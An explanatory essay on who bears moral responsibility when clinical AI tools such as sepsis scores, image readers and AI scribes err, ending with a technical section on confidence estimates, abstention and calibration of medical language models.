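# Moral responsibility for clinical AI errors: what human checking can and cannot do

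## What counts as an error by clinical AI, and what makes someone morally responsible for it?

Clinical AI is software, built by machine learning, that informs or makes decisions about patients' care. Hospitals and general practices use it to predict which patients will soon become seriously ill, look for disease in scans and write up consultations. An error is a difference between the system's output and the correct output, whoever or whatever caused it. The word doesn't imply blame, unlike "mistake," which implies an agent who could have done otherwise.

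Health systems usually give a clinician the power to accept, change or reject an AI's output before it reaches the patient. Wrong outputs sometimes reach patients anyway. Who is responsible then depends on what kind of error it was, and on what a person must have known and controlled before it is fair to blame them.

### Risk scores, image readers and language models

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) groups clinical AI by where it is used and how far it is regulated. Emergency departments use risk scores, which hospitals often develop locally and without regulation. Radiology departments use diagnostic AI, which regulators treat as medical device software. Primary care has adopted generative AI, often general-purpose products that no medical regulator oversees.

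The Epic Sepsis Model, from the records company Epic Systems, turns a patient's record into a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It scores emergency and hospital patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using its second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested that version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The typical error is therefore a false alarm, in which someone responds to an alert and finds that the patient does not have sepsis. The other 40% of sepsis cases are easier to overlook, because the score never reached the threshold before sepsis set in.

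The burden looks worse when counted by alert rather than by patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another test of the same model, found roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. The score can still give useful early warning. Wong and colleagues found that when it was right, it came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate tests.

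A risk score is hard to call wrong, though, because a patient at moderate risk who stays well does not show that the estimate was wrong. Errors appear only when a hospital picks a cut-off and treats everyone above it as a suspected case. The cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another.

Software that reads medical images makes errors more like those people make. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* describes software that searches children's X-rays for broken hips. The software marked normal growth plates, the bands of cartilage where a child's bone grows, as fractures, with confidence scores above 0.73. A junior radiologist and an emergency physician, reading without the software, also mistook normal features of growing bone for fractures.

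Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, ran a commercial tool in the background on 2,153 emergency head scans in Geneva. The tool missed 53 of 331 brain bleeds and flagged 101 scans that had none, ten of them because of calcium deposits. The trainee radiologists on duty missed 12 bleeds, and the tool caught six of those. The software was version 1.0, so the figures may not hold for later releases. The comparison also slightly favored the trainees, because the reference standard was the senior radiologist's final report, which started as the trainee's own draft.

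A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in answer to a prompt. Many patients will meet one as an AI scribe, which transcribes the consultation and drafts the note. About 40% of general practitioners in the UK say they have used a scribe, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*. In one error described in The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, a scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination," and a patient in England heard that they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had advised a patient to keep taking Prozac, a drug the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

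A note with one word missing reads as smoothly as a correct one. Healthwatch, England's statutory patient watchdog, considers it unclear whether AI scribes introduce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians do in their own notes (*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, 2026).

### Errors of fact and errors of value

All of these are errors of fact. A better reader or a later test can settle whether the child's hip was broken. An error of value occurs when a recommendation ignores what the patient wants, which can happen even when all the facts are correct.

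Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. As Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) point out in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, its developers trained it to avoid deaths. Most patients want to survive, most of the time, but a frail woman might have told her doctors that she would rather be comfortable than spend her last weeks in intensive care. The system works from vital signs and laboratory results, which don't include her wish, so its advice to treat her aggressively could be accurate about her chances and still be wrong for her.

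Errors about a patient's priorities are hard to count. Wong and Pedrini could each score software against a reference standard, but the only standard for a patient's priorities is what the patient says when asked. Some settings that look purely technical also involve value judgments. A hospital that lowers its sepsis threshold will catch more cases but send staff to more false alarms, and it cannot use statistics to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case.

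The distinction matters more as the software gets better at factual questions. On complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems working alone can outperform doctors who have access to the same systems, according to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), though such tasks cover only part of clinical practice. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or beats doctors at diagnosis. They argue that clinicians must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome, however accurate the software becomes. This claim about who ought to decide does not depend on doctors being better than software at guessing what patients want.

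### The control and epistemic conditions

Many philosophers hold that a person is morally responsible for an action, and can fittingly be praised or blamed for it, only if they meet two conditions, which Habli, Lawton and Porter trace back to Aristotle. The person must have control over the decision or action (the control condition) and understand the action and its likely consequences well enough (the epistemic condition). Losing control through recklessness is no excuse, and neither is negligent ignorance. For example, a doctor who never opens an alert is not excused by not knowing what was in it.

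Habli gives a simple example in the University of York's *How AI might be throwing moral responsibility in healthcare off balance* (2020). An intensive care clinician reviews everything known about a patient with sepsis and decides to give more fluid. She controls the decision and understands it. If software interprets the data and advises more fluid, she still gives the order, but she hasn't interpreted the data herself.

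The AI Clinician shows how much that changes. It takes 48 features from the electronic record and recommends broad dose ranges for each four-hour window. The doctor makes the final choice, and Habli and colleagues grant that she meets both conditions for that choice, but they say this is only half of the account. She cannot alter the system's reasoning once it is under way or be sure that it reflects her clinical intentions, which nobody could specify completely when designing it. Some bedside facts never enter the record, such as fluid lost through the skin and breath, so the system might advise more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. The software also accepts bizarre blood results that a doctor might disregard as probable laboratory errors. And because the underlying model does not use the patient's earlier states, it could recommend abrupt dose changes that go against usual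 practice.

Her understanding is also limited. Even the system's designers cannot follow many of its decisions. Specialists also still disagree about the right balance of fluid and vasopressors in sepsis, so it can be unclear what the correct output would have been, and therefore whether there was an error.

Habli and colleagues conclude that the doctor faces a dilemma. She can work out her own view of the best treatment, in which case the software adds little, or follow the advice blindly, which weakens both conditions further. This seems too stark for some uses, since a radiologist can look again at a spot that software has marked without rereading the whole scan. The dilemma applies where checking the advice means redoing the reasoning, as with sepsis doses. The argument also rests on the system's design rather than its use with patients, since in 2020 the AI Clinician was a proof of concept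 that its developers had tested only on past records.

On this analysis, nobody involved, including the developers and safety engineers, robustly meets the traditional conditions for being morally responsible for the system's decisions. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although nobody meets the conditions for blame.

Both conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree, depending partly on the workplace. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who list what a clinician needs for real oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. Knowledge is part of the epistemic condition, while authority and the ability to intervene are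 part of the control condition. Both conditions require time, which is the hardest of the four for a busy clinic to provide.

### Blame, explanation, duty and liability

"Responsible" has several meanings, and a London case helps to separate them. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. After he went to the hospital with tonsillitis, an AI tool called Annie produced a summary that listed type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease, and gave the hospital's address as "Care Road" in "Health City." A member of staff whose job was to review such summaries spotted the errors and began correcting them, but was distracted and saved the original version.

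Blame concerns what a person has already done. Habli and colleagues follow a philosophical tradition that treats it as a social practice of reacting, for example with resentment, when others fall short of what we may expect of them. The reviewer in London had noticed the errors, so ignorance does not excuse the reviewer. How much blame is fair depends on the lapse in control and on whether the reviewer could have avoided it. Another health service employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces summaries that bad.

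A person can owe an explanation without deserving any blame. When a clinician follows a recommendation that she could neither control nor fully understand, Habli and colleagues think it reasonable for the patient to want to know why. In the London case, an NHS representative explained the episode as a one-off human error. A patient who wrote to Healthwatch got a poorer explanation. After an AI summary gave her a false diagnosis, she was told it was a typo.

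Forward-looking duties apply before anything goes wrong. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires users of AI scribes to check each note or letter before adding it to the record. A doctor who files notes unread breaches that duty even if every note is correct.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or answer for it. Habli and colleagues stress that liability and moral responsibility can each exist without the other. A hospital may have to pay for an employee's carelessness even if its managers did nothing wrong. The London patient suffered only an evening's worry and an unnecessary invitation, so a court would have little to compensate even if the reviewer was to blame.

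### The thyroid nodule

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinician review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They open with the case of an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid, a gland in the neck, by ultrasound. She finds a nodule, or lump, and judges it to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. She has to accept the flag or override it.

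Base rates suggest that her nodule is benign. *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules*, a British consensus statement by Moorthy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), reports that up to 68% of people have detectable thyroid nodules and that fewer than 10% of nodules are malignant. Most of these cancers are tiny and slow-growing, and they rarely affect how long the patient lives. When so few nodules are malignant, even a good tool raises many false alarms. Suppose ten of 100 nodules are malignant, and a tool catches nine of the ten cancers but wrongly flags one in five benign nodules. It would flag nine cancers and 18 benign nodules. The chance of cancer should be lower still for a nodule that a specialist has already judged to be a cyst.

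Accepting the flag can change whether the patient has a needle biopsy. British guidelines call for one when a nodule looks indeterminate, suspicious or malignant on ultrasound, with some leeway for small nodules, but normally not when it looks benign. A purely cystic nodule does not need one, according to BMJ Best Practice's *Intrathyroidal hyperplastic/neoplastic*. The biopsy itself is minor compared with what may follow. *Optimizing Thyroid Nodule Management With Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how AI might reduce needless biopsies, cites earlier work in which up to half of the nodules proved benign after biopsy and some patients had unnecessary surgery to remove part or all of the gland. Even a benign biopsy result can leave clinicians unsure what to do, and Moorthy and colleagues list benign cells after a suspicious ultrasound as one such situation.

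If the endocrinologist overrides the tool, she immediately has to document her decision, reassure a patient who may know about the flag, and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the patient's cancer will have gone untreated for longer than it should have, and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay.

The burdens of these mistakes fall on different people. If she wrongly accepts the AI's recommendation, the patient bears nearly all of the harm, and the episode may never look like an error because a benign biopsy result is good news. If she wrongly overrides it, the harm is attributed to her. A doctor who wanted only to protect herself would therefore have reason to order the biopsy even when she was fairly sure the patient did not need it. The decision also involves a value judgment, because patients differ in how much intervention they would accept to rule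 out a small chance of a slow cancer.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output with too little scrutiny, also inclines her to defer to the tool. Because the tool is opaque, meaning that a user cannot find out why it gave a particular output, she cannot settle the disagreement by checking what it responded to in the image.

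## Does a system need moral understanding to notice its own errors?

The thyroid tool flagged a nodule and left the endocrinologist to work out whether the flag was wrong. One explanation for why this job falls to clinicians is that software has no grasp of right and wrong, and so cannot tell when it has gone wrong itself. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Noticing an error takes a standard of correctness, a comparison of the output with that standard, and a reason to care about any gap.
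2. A system without moral understanding, meaning a grasp of why things are right or wrong that carries over to new cases, has none of these.
3. Clinical AI has no moral understanding.
4. Therefore humans must notice its errors.

In this argument, false statements and bad decisions count as the same kind of error. The claim that software lacks all three requirements is untrue for errors of fact but much closer to the truth for errors of value, though partly for a different reason from the one given.

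### Errors that a simple test can find

A checksum is a number that a computer calculates from a piece of data and stores or sends with it. Another computer can repeat the calculation and reject the data if the answers differ. NHS numbers, which identify patients in England, have a checksum as their tenth digit. To check an NHS number, a computer multiplies the first nine digits by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 2, adds up the results, divides the total by 11 and subtracts the remainder from 11. The answer should match the tenth digit (an answer of 11 counts as 0). If a receptionist mistypes one digit, the answer no longer matches and the computer rejects the number. The computer needs no moral understanding to compare the number with a standard and respond to a mismatch.

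Slightly more sophisticated tests would catch some of clinical AI's errors. Checking a list of hospital addresses would have exposed the made-up address in the London summary. A second program could compare a scribe's note with a transcript of the consultation and flag a missing "null", though this program would also make errors. Clinical AI doesn't need moral understanding to identify its doubtful outputs, but only measurement can show how well it does so.

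Machine learning depends on comparisons with a standard. During training, an image-reading network produces an answer, and a procedure measures how far that answer is from the label people gave the image. The procedure then adjusts the network's settings to narrow the gap. It treats the labels as correct, so it cannot detect errors in them.

Sometimes a standard exists but is unavailable when the software produces its output. The tool that missed brain bleeds in Geneva did not have the senior radiologist's final report, which would have made the tool unnecessary. It lacked information that a trainee alone with the same scan would also lack.

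A system can detect a gap without caring about it, as a smoke detector does with fire. It needs a "reason to care" only in the sense that a gap must trigger a response, and an alarm meets that requirement. Caring matters earlier, when someone decides which gaps deserve an alarm, as a hospital does when it sets the threshold for its sepsis score. People with moral understanding should therefore help to set the standard, but this is a different job from watching a screen for errors, and often different people do it.

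### Why tools err but do not make mistakes

The philosopher Dina Babushkina argues that software can make errors without making mistakes. She counts any wrong result as an error, but calls it a mistake only when the failure is connected to what somebody was thinking. She sets one epistemic and two rational constraints on calling a failure a mistake.

The epistemic constraint is that a person is mistaken only if she was trying to reach the correct judgment and failed. A man who has left his wallet at home and sincerely accuses an acquaintance of stealing it is mistaken. If he knew where the wallet was, he would be lying, and if he did not care about the truth, he would be bullshitting.

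The rational constraints concern freedom. First, a person can make a mistake only if she is able to leave the path that guarantees the correct result. Babushkina compares someone without that option to a hamster in a wheel, which cannot veer left or right. Second, it is reasonable to attribute a failure to someone's mistake only if she was at liberty to depart from the path laid down for her. This matters because the attribution licenses others to blame, correct or punish her. The man who made the accusation about the stolen wallet would have an excuse if a hypnotist had planted his belief.

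Tools fail all three tests. A blood pressure monitor with a low battery gives a wrong reading, but it wasn't trying to be right and had no freedom to do otherwise. The mistakes belong to people, such as a programmer who skipped proper validation or a clinician who ran a model on patients unlike those in its training data. Blaming the software would hide their mistakes. Babushkina still distinguishes AI from other tools because it is harder to explain than most and can quickly repeat the same wrong result across many patients.

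Babushkina's account gives the argument from missing moral understanding less support than it may seem to. Her constraints determine who a mistake can be attributed to, but the argument is about who can register an error, and she herself separates the two. A checksum has no aims and cannot act otherwise, yet it registers errors very well. Someone could accept her account of mistakes and still expect software to catch many of its own factual errors.

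### What diagnosis would lose

In her second argument, Babushkina grants, for the sake of discussion, that an AI system might be more than a tool and capable of mistakes. She argues that a wrong diagnosis would still not be the system's mistake, because the system was never diagnosing anyone.

She imagines a traveler between possible worlds who falls ill with fatigue, chest pain and difficulty breathing. In one world his diagnostician is Π, a human who works exactly as an image-reading neural network does. Π receives a picture, measures the color values of each small segment and compares the result with patterns that somebody else has prepared. Π then reports that the picture is 10% similar to the pattern for "condition x," 40% to "condition y" and 50% to "condition w." She doesn't know that the picture shows lungs or how the labels were chosen, and she never meets the traveler or hears about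 his symptoms.

In the other world he sees Ω, who follows best practice from medical textbooks. She takes his history, examines him, orders any tests she needs and keeps checking her hypothesis against what he tells her.

Suppose Π's answer turns out to be wrong. The traveler wanted to know what was wrong with him, but Π had only measured how closely one image resembled some others. If hospitals treated such a measurement as a diagnosis, patients could lose an explanation of what causes their symptoms. Hospitals could also overlook patients' own goals. A patient may care more about a chronic itch or mood swings than about the immediate threats to life that someone else chose to screen for.

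Among the things Π lacks, Ω's ways of doubting herself bear most directly on noticing errors. Ω can ask a colleague, or realize that her diagnosis doesn't account for the fatigue. Π cannot even find out whether the cases behind her patterns included anyone like the traveler. Teaching Π ethics would not help, because her trouble is that she has only one picture and one method.

The argument applies less well to newer systems. Babushkina had in mind image-reading networks, which she thought incapable of a creative search for hypotheses. A large language model that reads the whole record, questions the patient and revises a list of possible diagnoses is much less like Π. Her point about goals applies better to newer systems, since a system could explain every symptom correctly without any information about what the patient wants from treatment.

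### What moral understanding is

Philosophers have studied moral understanding through a puzzle about advice. Most people see nothing wrong with trusting a friend on whether animals can suffer, but it seems odder to accept on her word alone that eating them is wrong. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, asks why this seems odd, given that a person could gain moral knowledge this way. She answers that the person would know that something is wrong without understanding why.

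On Hills's account, someone who understands why a moral claim is true judges correctly that it is true and what makes it true, and also has six abilities. She can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reason and supply the reason when given the conclusion, and she can also do both in similar cases.

Suppose it would be wrong to give a woman chemotherapy because it would make her last weeks miserable and she has said she does not want that. A trainee who has heard this from a senior doctor may know that the treatment would be wrong, and even why. The trainee understands it if they can also see that the same reason counts against a grueling operation for a man with similar wishes, but not against chemotherapy for someone who would put up with any misery to reach a daughter's wedding.

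People usually can't acquire such abilities just by being told, just as they can't learn to swim that way. Hills values these abilities because they let a person judge new cases correctly and act for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but in Hills's view his action lacks moral worth.

Other philosophers think that understanding why something is wrong is just knowing why it is wrong. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong. She objects that Hills's list is too narrow and cannot explain why first-person experience matters.

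What software could achieve depends partly on which account is right. Researchers can test for Hills's six abilities, and her list does not mention feeling or consciousness, although a skeptic could say that only conscious beings make judgments. If having been ill helps a person understand what a patient must endure during treatment, software has a disadvantage that tests of those abilities might not reveal.

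### Longer life or more comfort

The argument that a system needs moral understanding to notice its own errors is strongest when a treatment would extend a patient's life but reduce their comfort. According to *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, most algorithms recommend whatever maximizes life expectancy, although some patients would prefer whatever minimizes pain. Such advice would be wrong for the frail sepsis patient who wanted comfort, even if it matched all the data, and repeating the calculation would only produce the same advice.

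*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* explains why a clinician can't correct for this just by learning what goal the developers gave the system. Alice, a patient deciding about chemotherapy, prefers a longer life to a comfortable one because she wants to see her granddaughter born. A system that maximizes years of life could match her stated preference and still give her the wrong advice. If chemotherapy would not let her live until the birth, she would lose her reason for enduring it.

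Software can catch some errors of this kind. If the record contains a patient's refusal of intensive care, a program can flag any plan that includes such care, about as mechanically as it checks an NHS number. Alice's case is harder because the crucial condition may appear nowhere in the record. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) counts recognizing missing information as one of five dimensions of moral competence, and argues that existing tests of language models examine it inadequately. The other four are identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, attaching reasons to them and reaching a coherent judgment. Recognizing missing information may be the most valuable of the five for clinical use, since a system that reliably prompted the doctor to ask Alice why she wanted more time would catch the error without settling any ethical question.

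More information would not always be enough, though. Alice may not know how much discomfort she would accept for a small chance of seeing the birth until somebody asks her. Until she decides, there may be no correct answer to compare the advice with, and even a doctor with excellent moral understanding could not judge it without talking to her. So detecting errors of value does require a human being, and first of all the patient.

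### Software that gives ethical advice

Some patients cannot make their own treatment decisions. Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, describe an elderly patient with advanced dementia and cancer. Chemotherapy might shrink her tumor, but it would probably bring only a marginal to moderate benefit and would considerably reduce her quality of life. Many large hospitals have clinical ethicists who help staff with such cases.

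Several researchers have proposed software for the role. Developers would train it on descriptions of cases and treatments that ethicists had labeled as permissible or problematic, then test it on new cases and correct its verdicts. The ethicists' consensus would give the software a standard for values, so even here it is not quite true that software must lack one.

Byrnes and Robinson object that staff would receive a verdict they could not explain. One of them, an ethicist, had advised on the case of a 17-year-old who had been HIV-positive since birth. Tired of medical routines, he began refusing his antiretroviral drugs during a hospital stay for something minor. His refusal distressed the nurses, and so did the thought of forcing the drugs on him. The ethicist agreed that forcing a life-saving drug on a patient can be right, especially when a single dose is enough. But staff would have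 to force this boy twice a day, indefinitely, and the long-term benefit depended on his cooperation. With this reasoning, the staff could explain to his family and to colleagues what they ought to do and why.

Software might have recommended the same course and even displayed the weight it gave to his autonomy and to his health. Byrnes and Robinson compare that kind of explanation to saying that a football team won because it scored more points. In Hills's terms, a bare verdict from software is moral testimony without reasons. The ethicist gave the nurses a reason they could use again, that a single dose might change the answer.

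A hospital could ask an LLM to supply the missing reasons. Byrnes and Robinson object with the example of an obstetrician who recommends a cesarean section so that he can play golf, then searches online for respectable reasons to give the patient. Those reasons may be good, but they are not why he recommended the operation. This is a fair objection to using an LLM to report why another program reached its verdict. It is less persuasive if the staff only want to know whether they should respect the boy's refusal, because they can judge the reasons on their merits. But an LLM might have produced equally fluent reasons for a wrong verdict, and then the explanation would do little to help anyone notice the error.

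Their other objection concerns authority. If staff are free to ignore the software, they will follow it only when it agrees with what they already wanted to do, so consulting it achieves nothing. If they must obey it, nobody can stop a bad recommendation, which might come from a gap in the training data or a typing error in the case description. A hospital that employed ethicists to check every verdict would hardly need the software.

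Clinicians are free to ignore human ethicists too. Byrnes and Robinson answer that staff feel some pressure to address an ethicist's reasons, and that an ethicist learns details from staff that would not fit into a form. That answer is weaker for a conversational system that asks questions and responds to objections. In their dilemma, Byrnes and Robinson also underrate optional advice, because an unexpected recommendation can make people look at a case again, which is sometimes enough to find an error.

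### Language models that state moral reasons

The premise that clinical AI has no moral understanding was easier to accept when the software only scored risks or read scans. LLMs can discuss moral dilemmas at length, and some of the evidence about them is impressive.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reanalyzed MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written checklists of what a good answer should cover. Leading models' answers had satisfied only about 60% to 75% of the checklists. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write checklists themselves for a sample of 100 cases, the models covered 83.6% to 89% of the philosophers' points. They also used AI models to rewrite the 44% of the philosophers' items that broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific, which raised the average score for the models' original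 answers from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is good evidence that LLMs can list the considerations that matter in a written dilemma, but weaker evidence that they understand them. Mistral 7B, a far smaller model, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three leading models. A test on which a small model can beat a leading one probably measures familiarity with the usual considerations more than skill in weighing them. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method cannot properly test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it, and they do not claim to have settled whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons.

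In *Nature*, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people's performance is often explained by their competence, but that good answers from an LLM do not establish that it has the same understanding. A model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), following Haas and colleagues, calls the "facsimile problem".

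Haas and colleagues propose tests that change one detail of a case at a time. In examples reported by UAB Reporter (2026), lying to one's spouse is easier to excuse if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week should make no difference. Such tests come close to Hills's requirement that a person be able to handle similar cases. Current models are not always consistent. In one experiment the group cites, models gave substantially different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open response.

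*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found another kind of mismatch in a study of 13 models. All of them mostly produced justifications typical of the two highest stages on a scale of moral development, but some paired these justifications with choices typical of lower stages. In a clinic, a model's output could praise a patient's autonomy and then recommend the treatment she had refused. The output would include the relevant standard, but the model would not have compared its recommendation with it.

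Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the *Nature* paper, doubts that any current system has moral competence but thinks future ones might. His reading of the evidence seems sensible, and it means that the premise is about today's models and might not hold for better ones.

### Can software be a moral agent?

Other writers think no improvement in the models would be enough. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) build on the work of the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, who saw medicine as a moral practice founded on a public promise to use one's skill for the good of the sick. Pellegrino held that a clinician must ask what can be wrong with the patient, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that AI helps answer the first two questions, but they say that the third takes practical wisdom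 and that software cannot have it.

Following Pellegrino, they hold that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility, and that AI does none of these things. A clinician has to justify applying general knowledge to a particular patient, respond to that patient's suffering, and recognize when to suspend a standard protocol to protect the patient's dignity. They do not think more data or better design would enable software to bear these responsibilities.

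Part of this case is conceptual, since no test score would show that a program can make a promise or deserve blame. The other part is about abilities. Researchers could test whether a program can recognize that a protocol doesn't suit a patient, but Omeljančiuk and colleagues do not. They are more careful about accuracy, writing that a clinician fails in her responsibility if she declines without justification to use a tool that has been shown to reduce errors, though her duty is to consult the tool, not to defer to it.

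Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, address why only people should be responsible when their decisions, like a program's outputs, have causes outside their control. Babushkina's constraints about freedom face the same difficulty. They answer that a responsible person can deliberate normally and is aware of her decisions as her own, whereas AI systems lack that awareness. Blaming an AI system would therefore send no message, because neither the system nor anyone else would regard the harm as the system's own doing. People may still suspend, reprogram or destroy a dangerous system to prevent harm, but this would not be punishment.

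The philosophers Floridi and Sanders argue that artificial agents can count as moral agents without having minds, a position they call "mind-less morality." Véliz, whom Verdicchio and Perin follow, replies that a being without sentience lacks the moral understanding that responsibility requires. Floridi and Sanders are more convincing about preventing harm than about answering for it. A program that reliably blocked harmful prescriptions would protect patients whether or not it had a mind. But if it failed and a patient died, its apology would mean little to the family.

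Gordon and Gunkel also object to denying AI moral status because it lacks inner properties such as free will. They would base moral status on relationships instead. Omeljančiuk and colleagues respond that the relationship that matters in medicine is the face-to-face encounter with a suffering person, which AI cannot enter. This seems too narrow even for doctors. A radiologist may never meet the patient whose scan she reads, but she is still responsible for reading it properly.

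## How well can clinical AI signal that it may be wrong?

A clinical AI system can only estimate how likely its output is to be right, because a diagnosis contains nothing like the digit in an NHS number that is used to check the others. If the estimate is low, the system can abstain by declining to answer or passing the case to a person. Developers can produce this estimate in several ways, some of which separate right outputs from wrong ones much better than others.

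### Where a warning can come from

An image-reading network gives each possible answer a raw score. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a network that sorts chest X-rays gives pneumonia a score of 4, heart failure 1 and a normal chest 0. The powers are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so pneumonia gets a probability of 94%. The probabilities add up to 100% even if the patient has a collapsed lung, which isn't on the list. The 94% therefore measures how far pneumonia is ahead of the other options on the developers' list, which is not the same as how likely the patient is to have it.

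An LLM also computes probabilities, one for each word or piece of a word that could come next, but most users never see them. Users can ask the model how sure it is, but it generates the number it gives as text, like the rest of its answer, and that number can be far from the internal probabilities. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five LLMs 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, after replacing the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer." Llama 3, a small open model, stated an average confidence of 97%. Its internal probability for the option it chose averaged 28%, barely above the 25% expected from picking one of four options at random.

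Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives another estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. If it answers ten times, with some randomness in its output, and names the same disease nine times, that is a better sign than if it names five different diseases. Repetition takes more computing, and it doesn't help when the model has learned something false, because the model will repeat the same wrong answer.

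Developers can also test the input instead of the answer. A separate program compares each new scan with the training scans and flags it if it is very different from all of them. This check could lead a tool trained on adults to reject a scan of a child's hip. But unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error, because an unusual scan may be easy to read and a scan that looks ordinary may show a rare disease.

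Some developers now attach a reliability estimate to each reading. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system for screening mammograms that indicates how far to trust the AI's interpretation. The system caught 93% of cancers (its sensitivity), and 94.6% of its negative results were correct. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so more than 99% of negative results would be correct even if every mammogram were called normal. The 94.6% therefore suggests that the test set had far more cancers than a screening clinic sees. Neither figure measures how often the system was right to warn that a reading might be unreliable.

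A hospital can use any of these estimates to make the system abstain. It sets a threshold, accepts the outputs that score above it and sends the rest to a clinician. A stricter threshold lets fewer confident errors through but also withholds more correct answers, as Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, so no single threshold suits every use.

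### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the outputs to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. In symbols, where ŷ is the system's answer, y the correct answer and c the confidence, this must hold for every value of p from 0 to 1:

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid c = p) = p$$

Calibration describes groups of outputs rather than individual ones. If a perfectly calibrated system reads 1,000 scans with 95% confidence in each, about 50 readings will be wrong. Every reading has the same confidence, so a radiologist can't use it to tell which ones are wrong. Finding them would mean rereading every scan, and about 19 out of 20 rereadings would change nothing.

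Real systems are rarely calibrated perfectly, and researchers usually measure the shortfall as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort n outputs into M bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then they average the differences, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

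Here |B<sub>m</sub>| is the number of outputs in bin m, acc is the share that are correct and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a system gives 600 outputs with 95% confidence and 90% of them are right, and 400 outputs with 70% confidence and 70% of them are right. The first bin contributes 0.6 × 0.05 and the second contributes 0, so the ECE is 0.03.

Boie and colleagues measured calibration, or how closely a model's stated certainty matches its accuracy, for six LLMs on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered a question, then received its answer and rated its certainty from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest error, 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063. GPT-4o had the highest, 0.127. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy, with 90.4% of answers correct, but fifth in calibration, so a hospital cannot infer one from the other.

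Averaged over the six models, the error also varied by subject, from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With only 100 questions per specialty, some of that spread must be due to chance, but a hospital that saw only the overall figure could not tell whether any subject was weak.

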